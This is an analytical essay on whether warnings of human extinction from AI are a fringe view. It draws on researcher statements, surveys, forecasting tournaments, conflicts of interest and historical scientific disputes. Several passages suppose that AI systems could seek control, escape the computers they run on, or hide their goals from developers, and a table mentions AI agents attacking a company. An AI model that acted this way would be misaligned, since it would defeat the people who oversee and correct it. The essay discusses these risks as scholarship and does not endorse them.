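The extinction warning reached a wider public when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Coxon said that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). He wrote on X that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" (Axios, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

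Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then put the chance of extinction at over 10%, an estimate Hinton endorsed. Common Dreams reports that the AI researcher Alex Turner agreed with Coxon. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave no figure but wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

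These statements show that employees of leading companies can now say such things openly and keep their jobs, quite unlike the reputation trap that Price describes in cold fusion. But they are a poor sample of opinion, because Hubinger and Nanda both work on safety, and a researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million has no reason to post about it when a colleague resigns. The number of people who choose 10% is also suspicious, because it is a round number and each person giving a new estimate had probably heard the previous ones.

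### Journals and governments

The extinction warning began largely outside academic computer science, in books and online forums, but it has since reached mainstream journals. In May 2024 *Science* published a paper by Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and others which warned that an uncontrolled advance in AI could end in human extinction. It was a policy article, so its publication shows that the editors thought the subject worth discussing, not that reviewers had confirmed a result. The long-established *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the AI Impacts survey in 2025.

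Researchers outside the two camps treat the matter as unsettled. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems repeatedly built better ones. He uses game theory to analyse whether one party should start this process when another faces the same choice.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to an official summary of the evidence. Its January 2025 edition describes the disagreement about loss of control without taking a side. Some experts consider it implausible, some likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe. The report had around a hundred contributors and allows for LeCun's opinion, which partly answers the objection a sceptic could raise to Bengio as chairman.

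The European Union has addressed the concern in two official texts, neither of which predicts extinction. Recital 110 of the 2024 AI Act, on systemic risks, mentions models that don't follow human intentions and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duties of its own. However, the code of practice that the EU published in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act lists loss of control as one of four risks they should assess.

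Much of the recital's language about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, so the two aren't independent judgments. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about controlling advanced AI, cites a brief from that panel on the risks of misaligned AI agents.

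Dozens of governments with quite different interests have publicly agreed that control over AI is a proper subject for study. Official interest can be misplaced, as when the US government spent about $20 million on research into psychic spying before giving up in 1995, but that was a small, mostly secret programme in one country. Governments haven't agreed on what to do about control over AI. Axios reports that when AI company staff asked for a slower pace in September 2026, the US Treasury answered that America can't pause because China won't.

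### How common is the near-zero view?

LeCun and Ng often sound as though they are defending common sense against a vocal minority, and the surveys give them some support. Most researchers worry more about things other than extinction, and 87% of respondents to the UCL survey thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks. LeCun's doubts about language models also had wide support until recently. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an AAAI survey of 475 people in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

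None of these positions is the same as the near-zero view. A researcher can be optimistic about AI, doubt that language models lead to AGI and still put the risk of extinction at 3%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of those who answered the main extinction question put the risk at 5% or more. Anyone who sincerely gives that answer thinks the risk deserves attention, so at most half of those respondents held the near-zero view. The true share was probably a good deal smaller, because answers of 1 or 2% are also far above Ng's estimate.

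In AI Impacts' previous survey, in 2022, 738 researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, and 25% answered zero. Some of them may have rounded down from a small number, but that is still a near-zero estimate. A quarter of the field is a large minority, and the people who hold this view include one of the three laureates for deep learning. Journals publish their arguments and governments listen to them, so by the standard used for the extinction warning, the near-zero view isn't fringe either.

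The largest group may well be people who rarely take part in the public debate. They work on fraud, bias or unreliable software, and if pressed would put the chance of extinction at a few percent. Since a few percent is not negligible, their estimate implies that they agree with the extinction warning, but many would be surprised to be counted on Hinton's side.

It is less clear how many researchers still answer zero, because AI Impacts collected the 25% figure in the summer of 2022. That was a few months before ChatGPT came out, and before Hinton and Bengio began warning about extinction.

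## Are the pioneers reliable judges of this question?

As with surveys of AI researchers, the four pioneers' opinions are useful only if their training covers the question. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) gives the example of Linus Pauling, whose expertise in chemistry didn't make him a good judge of medicine. After winning a Nobel Prize in chemistry, Pauling claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies, found no such benefits and dismissed him as a crackpot.

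One sign of a fringe claim is that its defenders lack standing in the field. Hinton and Bengio have standing in machine learning, but their standing counts for less, as does LeCun's and Ng's, if extinction risk is mostly a question about something other than machine learning.

### Five tests for a layperson

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how somebody who knows little about a subject can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggested five kinds of evidence:

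- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including degrees and prizes
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson usually can't check the arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only experts can tell whether they are true. But a layperson might notice that one expert always has a reply and the other never does. Goldman treats having replies as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that practised debaters can seem better informed than they are. Bengio does well on this test, because he has answered his critics one objection at a time in long essays. LeCun has answered some arguments and ridiculed others, while Ng mostly asks for better arguments. Still, this is only weak evidence in Bengio's favour,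 because people who think a worry is silly rarely write long essays about it.

The next two tests don't help much. Surveys show a divided field, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, not for their ability to predict what terrorists or governments would do with the technology.

### How much of the question is about machine learning?

Ballantyne's term for what Pauling did is epistemic trespassing, which means judging a question outside the field in which one's expertise was earned. On his account, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and the skill to interpret it. He points out that some questions, which he calls "hybridized", need evidence or skills from several fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, people need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could cause human extinction is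 a question of this kind too:

| Part of the question | Fields with relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| How soon could AI do most of what people can? | Machine learning, chip engineering, economics |
| Would training produce systems that seek control? | Machine learning |
| Could such a system escape from the computers it runs on? | Computer security |
| Would companies and governments stop it in time? | Politics, economics, law |
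| Could it kill everyone? | Biology, public health, nuclear security |
| How likely is all of this together? | Forecasting, statistics |

The four pioneers are well placed to judge the first part and are experts on the second, but they are well-informed amateurs on most of the rest.

Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is so low mainly because of judgments outside his own field. Only his first step, in which a leading AI system goes rogue, is mainly about machine learning, and he gave it a chance of one in 1,000. The other two steps concern whether anyone would raise the alarm and how well people guard nuclear weapons, and they make his final figure 10,000 times smaller. If a security specialist accepted Ng's first number but gave each of the other steps a 50% chance, the result would be 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000, which is 2,500 times Ng's estimate.

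The other three also trespass. Hinton was making a political forecast when he said that China wouldn't join a pause, and Bengio relies on biology when he argues that an engineered virus would be easier to release than to stop. LeCun's point about orangutans belongs to primatology. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness leave cognitive scientists in despair. (Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, so he isn't a complete outsider there.)

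Ballantyne thinks people who realise they are trespassing have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. Two of the three defences he considers fail here. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, but biologists clearly know things that matter about whether a virus could kill everyone. The second is that the trespasser's own field has already settled the question, but if machine learning had, its leaders would not be arguing.

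The remaining defence is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field, which they sometimes do. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. But their new task was almost the same as the old one. Predicting whether the United States and China will agree to slow down has much less in common with training a neural network. Ballantyne adds that people whose skills don't carry over often believe that they do.

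Levy and Varley are more forgiving in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers can use this kind of defence more often than most philosophers think, as long as they know when and to whom to defer. Ng partly met this condition when he asked biologists about biological weapons. Hinton's 10% estimate and LeCun's confidence that companies will build safe systems seem to be based less on the views of specialists in other fields.

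A call for modesty doesn't necessarily weaken Ng's position more than Hinton's, even though Ng is far more certain. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million means he is 99.99999% sure that his scenario won't happen, whereas Hinton, at 10%, thinks survival is much more likely than extinction. But people can be nearly certain of some things without any expertise, such as that aliens won't invade this year. Someone who becomes less sure of their own reasoning has to fall back on a starting estimate, and Ng and Hinton would choose very different ones.

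### Do the doubters know the arguments?

AI safety researchers are obvious candidates for experts on the danger, since they study it for a living. Goldman distinguishes between knowing the answers to a field's main questions and knowing the existing arguments about them. Safety researchers can't yet claim to know the answers, but they should know the arguments well. Do other AI researchers know them too?

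*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 who were emailed. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%), but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Many evidently wanted researchers to take the subject seriously without being very worried themselves.

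Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the name for Hinton's argument that control is useful for almost any goal. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew fewer of these concepts tended to be less concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea.

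Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. If so, the doubters' opinions should count for less. But the cause could also run the other way, if people who are already worried go into safety work and learn its vocabulary there. People who know astrological terms such as "trine" are probably more likely than average to believe in horoscopes, but that doesn't mean astronomers reject astrology because they haven't studied it enough.

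The survey can't separate the two explanations, but it contains some clues. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the idea that the risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample also included roughly ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. A few people who knew all the terms and were very worried could produce a good part of such a weak correlation.

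Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, Russell's text should have had more effect, although people can learn only so much from a text that takes under five minutes to read. Both explanations are probably partly right. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so sceptics could make a similar complaint about them.

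Ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for LeCun's and Ng's views. LeCun debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019, and Ng has talked to many of the leading people who fear extinction from AI.

### What did the four predict before?

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert could know this in advance, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can look up and check. The four pioneers have all made predictions about AI that people can now at least partly check.

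| Pioneer | Date | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | February 2015 | AI might "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years | Too early to judge the date, but AI agents have already attacked a real company |
| Hinton | 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most | The US has more radiologists than in 2016, and a shortage |
| Bengio | Before 2023 | Human-level AI is decades to centuries away | Unsettled; in 2023 he cut this to 5 to 20 years |
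| LeCun | January 2022 | No language model could learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year |

Hinton made the most famous failed prediction at a conference in Toronto, where he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would soon do better. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was on stage with Hinton and nobody objected.

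Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. That fairly describes the technical part of his prediction, but his advice to stop training radiologists was about the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients. America's public health insurers pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also helped make scans cheaper and faster, so doctors order more of them, and caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton was wrong mainly about medicine, law and economics, as one would expect from Ballantyne's account of trespassing.

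Ng has been more consistent. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview also carried by Robohub (2015), he compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That December he used overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI might still be hundreds or thousands of years away.

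Nobody can show after eleven years that Ng's forecast about the next thousand years is wrong, but he also gave a reason that people can check. In 2015, he argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had processed far more text than any person and still translated far worse. Machine translation improved enormously over the next few years. Ng could reply that this took a new algorithm, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and today's language models use. In that case, he was right that a different algorithm was needed, but it arrived only two years later.

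LeCun made his prediction about the table on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn such things because nobody writes them down. One of his successes was arguing in 2016 that machines would do most of their learning from raw, unlabelled data, much as developers now train language models. When he argued in 2023 that errors pile up, he made no exception for mathematics and software, but he does now.

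All four also backed neural networks when much of the field doubted the approach, and they were right. This is a good reason to listen to them about AI in general, but it doesn't help in choosing between them.

These records suggest where each side is more likely to go wrong. LeCun and Ng have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, as did Hinton and Bengio before 2023. In his prediction about radiologists, Hinton overestimated how quickly a capable system would change the world outside the laboratory. The extinction warning depends on both kinds of prediction, so it makes sense to be wary of LeCun and Ng when they say that dangerous systems are far away, and of Hinton when he predicts the effects of what a system could do.

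But a few predictions from each of the four aren't enough to rank them as forecasters. The examples also aren't a fair sample, since people remember the remark about radiologists partly because it turned out so badly.

An estimate like Hinton's 10% is even harder to check. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, about five should happen. If none do, the estimates are probably wrong, because correct estimates would produce that result only about 0.5% of the time. Extinction can happen only once, so there will never be 50 cases to count. But people can check forecasts about the steps that would lead to it, such as whether AI systems will hide their goals from developers, or whether other systems will report the ones that do.

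### Are trained forecasters better judges?

Turning evidence from many fields into a probability is a skill of its own, so perhaps people who are good at it should have more say. In 2022, a team that included the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought together 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world events. From June to October, the participants estimated the chance of several disasters, argued in teams and revised their estimates.

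The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In a follow-up the next year, 22 people chosen for their opposing views spent eight weeks on the question. The sceptics' final estimate was about 0.1%, and the worried group's was about 20%.

Some people found the tournament reassuring because superforecasters have the better general record, but on one of its near-term questions the superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the experts did. Their median date for AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, the experts' was 2030, and AI reached it in July 2025. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or so and often have plenty of precedents, which is very different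 from forecasting a new technology over 80 years.

The same research group now surveys experts and superforecasters regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

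| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates include catastrophes short of extinction, so extinction must be less likely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median for extinction was a quarter of their 12% median for such a catastrophe. If the same ratio held in 2026, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. Both are well below Hinton's 10 to 20%, but even the lower one is 50,000 times Ng's estimate.

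Superforecasters no longer give lower risk estimates than experts on every question. Their median estimate was 70% for the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, meaning one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%.

### Who gains from fear, and who from calm?

In October 2023, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves instead of the public. If the law required $10 million of safety tests for every new model, for example, Google could easily afford them but a small startup couldn't. In his Senate statement that December, Ng added that non-profits can raise money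 to fight "phantoms" they have invented, and that individuals can earn speaking fees. He also accepted that some people's worries are sincere.

Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which didn't fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy (Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes both men). He has since given his age as another reason for leaving, which weakens this reply. He does add, in Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, that people can't take a company's money without being influenced by it. He no longer has an employer to please, and he probably doesn't need speaking fees, since Google paid $44 million for the company he founded with two students, according to Startup Daily.

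LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. Their warnings about the danger could be sincere and entirely correct and still help those companies.

The companies' behaviour gives Ng's charge some support. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that the government license powerful AI models. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill passed by California's legislature in 2024 that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Companies that wanted strict rules to keep out smaller rivals might have been expected to welcome the bill.

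Ng repeated the charge in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Constantin reports that the resignation post had 150 million views and that other tech workers soon copied its format for jokes. Her outlet found imitation rather than a coordinated campaign.

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else and encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are too clever for the public to understand. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, which is good advertising. But Ball also thinks that many of the people giving these warnings believe them, and he notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, long before companies were selling chatbots. The industry may have spread the story and profited from it, but it didn't invent it. Alan Turing said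 in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

People can also profit from playing down the risk. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and would have suffered from limits on open-source AI. His current company, AMI Labs, is more likely to attract investors if they agree that language models are a dead end. Ng runs an investment fund, and Fox Business lists the AI firm Landing AI and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI among his other ventures. He complains that talk of extinction discourages students from entering the field, and some of those students would be his customers.

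Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, depends on donors and would find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying about extinction risk. One of its first donors was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on that risk for many years.

These ventures probably didn't cause their founders' opinions, because the opinions came first. Ng was joking about Mars in 2015, when he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. LeCun was already arguing with Russell at least five years before he started AMI Labs, and Bengio became alarmed two years before he started LawZero. More likely, LeCun and Bengio each founded an organisation to act on what they already believed. But either would now have a lot to lose by changing his mind.

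Motives other than money can also bias an expert. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio blamed his years of ignoring the danger on motivated reasoning (believing what one wants to be true). LeCun and Ng could be doing the same, since AI is their life's work too. Bengio could also be overcorrecting now, as people sometimes do out of guilt for ignoring a danger.

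A person's motive for making an argument can't show that the argument is wrong. If a smoke alarm salesman points out a frayed wire in someone's kitchen, the owner can inspect the wire, and the salesman's earnings don't change how dangerous it is. Motives matter more when people can't check a claim for themselves. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference is a good reason to give less weight to a company-funded researcher's word, though it doesn't prove that any particular drug is useless.

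A warning is weaker evidence when the expert giving it gains from alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a layperson starts with a 20% belief that some danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is therefore four times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise the layperson's belief to 50%. An expert who gains from alarm would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his warning should raise the belief from 20% to only about 27%. Reassurance from an expert who profits from giving it should be discounted in the same way.

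This discount applies most to statements like Hinton's 10% and LeCun's "zero concerns", which a layperson has to take largely on trust. It applies much less to Bengio's premises and Ng's three steps, because both men have published their reasoning and specialists in security or biology can check the parts that neither is trained to judge.

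## Have eminent scientists split like this before, and who was right?

Famous scientists have contradicted each other, or their whole field, many times, and seven of those disputes are useful to compare with the one over AI. In three of them, Linus Pauling, the physicist Julian Schwinger and two scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS defended claims that stayed fringe. In a fourth, many geologists rejected continental drift for about fifty years before their field accepted it. The other three were about atomic energy, genetic engineering and the smoke from a nuclear war, and in each, somebody saw a danger before anyone had come to harm.

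### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Pauling had already won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace when he published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* in 1970. He had helped trace sickle-cell anaemia to a faulty molecule, but he had no training as a doctor. He argued that large daily doses of vitamin C would prevent many colds and make the rest milder. According to *Vitamin C supplementation and the common cold* (1997), he based his estimate of the benefit on a single trial. In that trial, children at a Swiss skiing camp, who are not typical of the population, had fewer and shorter colds if they took a gram a day.

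Medical researchers took the claim seriously enough to run over two dozen new trials. *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (Hemilä and Chalker, 2013) pooled the results. Among 10,708 people in the general population, regular doses had almost no effect on the risk of catching a cold. Adults who took the vitamin every day had colds 8% shorter, so a week-long cold would end about half a day early. Starting the vitamin after symptoms began had no consistent effect. The only large benefit was among 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, whose risk of a cold fell by about half.

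So Pauling was wrong that most people would benefit greatly from vitamin C, but right that it has some effect. Hemilä and Chalker (2022), in *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, complain that doctors have ignored even the small effect. One of their examples is a 1975 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, in which people on the highest dose had 17% shorter colds. The researchers suggested a placebo effect, because some participants had guessed what was in their capsules by tasting them. Hemilä and Chalker object that the analysis behind this explanation left out 42% of the colds. They are hardly neutral, but a field that has rejected exaggerated claims for a treatment could easily overlook a smaller benefit.

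Pauling's claims about cancer held up less well. He and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that dying patients lived longer on high doses of vitamin C, but they hadn't assigned patients to the treatment at random. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials. *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979) reports that the survival curves for vitamin and placebo nearly overlapped among 150 people with advanced cancer, whose median survival was about seven weeks. Pauling's side argued that the vitamin worked best in patients who hadn't had chemotherapy, so the clinic recruited 100 who hadn't. *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985) reports no benefit for them either. Pauling then accused the journal's editor of joining a "conspiracy to suppress the truth", according to Richards (1991).

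A better objection was that Cameron's patients had received some of the vitamin through a drip, while the Mayo patients only swallowed it. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* explains that a drip produces much higher levels in the blood. The two trials therefore didn't rule out a benefit from injections, though they counted heavily against treating cancer with pills.

### Julian Schwinger and cold fusion

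Schwinger was much closer to his own subject. He had shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in physics for his theory of how light and matter interact, and nuclear physics was one of his earliest interests. But the cold fusion experiments were electrochemistry, which was not his field.

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode had produced more heat than chemistry could explain. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and they thought its nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Physicists had two strong reasons to doubt this. The nuclei repel each other far too strongly to fuse at room temperature, and ordinary deuterium fusion would have given off nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger everyone in the room. Schwinger suggested that the regular lattice of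 palladium atoms changed how the nuclei behaved.

Most physicists turned against the claim within months. According to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989), nearly forty speakers at its meeting in early May offered very little support for the experiment. A panel for the US Department of Energy reported largely negative findings that November. In *Julian Schwinger*, his former colleague Kimball Milton writes that *Physical Review Letters* rejected Schwinger's first paper on the subject in a way he found insulting, and that he resigned from the society, which publishes the journal. Cold fusion became a fringe subject even though, according to Milton, Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Nobel laureate Willis Lamb also spoke favourably of it.

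Schwinger did not give up on cold fusion at once. In a lecture in Salt Lake City, quoted in *Julian Schwinger*, he said, "I have retained my belief in the importance of the lattice." But Milton (2017), in *Reminiscences of Julian Schwinger*, writes that Schwinger eventually realised it could not be right.

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that physicists closed the case on cold fusion too soon. They retell Caltech physicist David Goodstein's account of a seminar in Rome in December 1993, where his friend Franco Scaramuzzi reported that new experiments had answered the main criticisms of the 1989 work. Scaramuzzi also said that extra heat appeared almost every time once the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. The professors listened politely and came away sorry that such a good scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion. By then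 journals almost never published papers on the subject, and its supporters rarely criticised each other for fear of helping their opponents. Such isolation lowers the quality of a field's research, which then makes the isolation look deserved.

Cold fusion researchers helped write *Gatekeeping*, which admits that the history it gives is partial. It points out that the American and European governments have recently funded cold fusion research. But a team funded by Google spent several years looking for the effect and reported in *Nature* in 2019 that it had found no evidence. There is still no cold fusion experiment that any competent laboratory can repeat at will.

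### Peter Duesberg, Kary Mullis and HIV

Duesberg's case shows that experts can go wrong within their own field. He was a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had done celebrated work on cancer genes in retroviruses, the family of viruses that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first medicine for the disease. Mullis was an outsider by comparison. He won a Nobel Prize in 1993 for inventing a way to copy DNA, and he had done no research on AIDS when he wrote the foreword to Duesberg's 1996 book.

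Other scientists did engage with Duesberg's argument, and in 1988 *Science* printed a debate between him and three leading AIDS researchers. The best evidence against him came from British haemophiliacs, whose doctors had treated them with clotting factor made from donated blood. Only some batches contained HIV, so some patients caught the virus while others with the same illness and the same kind of treatment did not. Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported in 1995 that among people with severe haemophilia, the annual death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 for the uninfected but had reached 81 per 1,000 for the infected by 1991–92, a difference that recreational drugs can't explain.

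New combinations of drugs against HIV came into use in 1996, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half the next year. Duesberg, who died in January 2026, never changed his mind. Taking a fringe claim seriously can also be a deadly mistake. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, invited Duesberg to join an advisory panel on AIDS. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the South African government's delay in providing HIV drugs led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives.

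### How much does a Nobel Prize count for?

More than 600 people have won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine. If only one in a hundred of them took up a claim that the relevant field had rejected, enthusiasts could still quote six laureates. Support from one or two eminent scientists therefore doesn't stop a claim from being fringe, because a claim could easily attract that many by chance.

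The share of leading experts who support a claim is more informative than whether any eminent scientist supports it. Schwinger and Lamb were two of several dozen living physics laureates, and hardly any leading AIDS researchers agreed with Duesberg. Hinton and Bengio are two of the three people who won the Turing Award for deep learning. Three is a tiny group, but Duesberg would have needed the support of about two-thirds of the discoverers of HIV to match that share.

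### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist and polar explorer, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He noted that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that rocks and fossils match across the Atlantic. Ice sheets had also left scratches on rocks in places that are now hot.

Most geologists in the United States rejected Wegener's idea that the continents move, and a symposium in New York in 1926 was largely hostile. They had a serious objection to his proposed mechanism. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, but the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak.

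Some excellent geologists backed Wegener anyway. Arthur Holmes, a pioneer of dating rocks by their radioactivity, suggested in the late 1920s that heat inside the Earth makes the rock beneath the crust circulate very slowly and carry the continents with it. Alexander du Toit, who had mapped much of South Africa, went to South America and found that the rocks there matched in detail. Drift was more popular among geologists in the southern hemisphere, who could see some of the best evidence for themselves. The idea was never fringe everywhere, and Holmes included it in a standard textbook.

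The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, and as it cools it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which occasionally reverses. If the sea floor spreads outwards from a ridge, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on both sides. For example, if each side moves a centimetre a year, a reversal from 700,000 years ago should show up seven kilometres from the ridge in both directions. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published this idea in 1963. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. By 1966 ships had found strikingly symmetrical stripes, and within about two years most earth scientists accepted that continents move. Wegener had died in 1930, and Jeffreys, who lived until 1989, never accepted the idea.

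Hinton and Bengio's position isn't much like that of Wegener, to whom supporters of unpopular ideas like to compare themselves. Wegener had plenty of physical evidence that continents had moved but couldn't adequately explain why. Hinton and Bengio propose a cause, AI systems that seek control because it helps with almost any goal, but the event they warn about hasn't happened, so it has left no traces.

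### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic energy

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cambridge laboratory where physicists had split the atom with a beam of protons the year before. Most of the protons missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it released.

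Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and had no university post, read about the speech in the newspaper. By his own account, he thought of a way around Rutherford's objection soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't push it away. If a neutron broke up a nucleus and released two more neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. Eighty doublings would be enough to split about a kilogram of uranium. Szilard saw that this could make a bomb, and he assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

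Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He considered beryllium and tested indium, and neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it might as well drop the patent. A few days earlier, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found that neutrons split uranium. In August 1939 Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. His colleague Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction.

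Rutherford's remark dismissing atomic energy is weaker evidence than it looks for the view that experts underestimate new dangers, though people who hold that view often cite it. Other leading physicists, including Einstein, also doubted that atomic energy was practical, but none of them had heard Szilard's idea, so they hadn't rejected it. Rutherford was right about proton beams. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less dismissive in private and advised a senior British official to monitor the subject.

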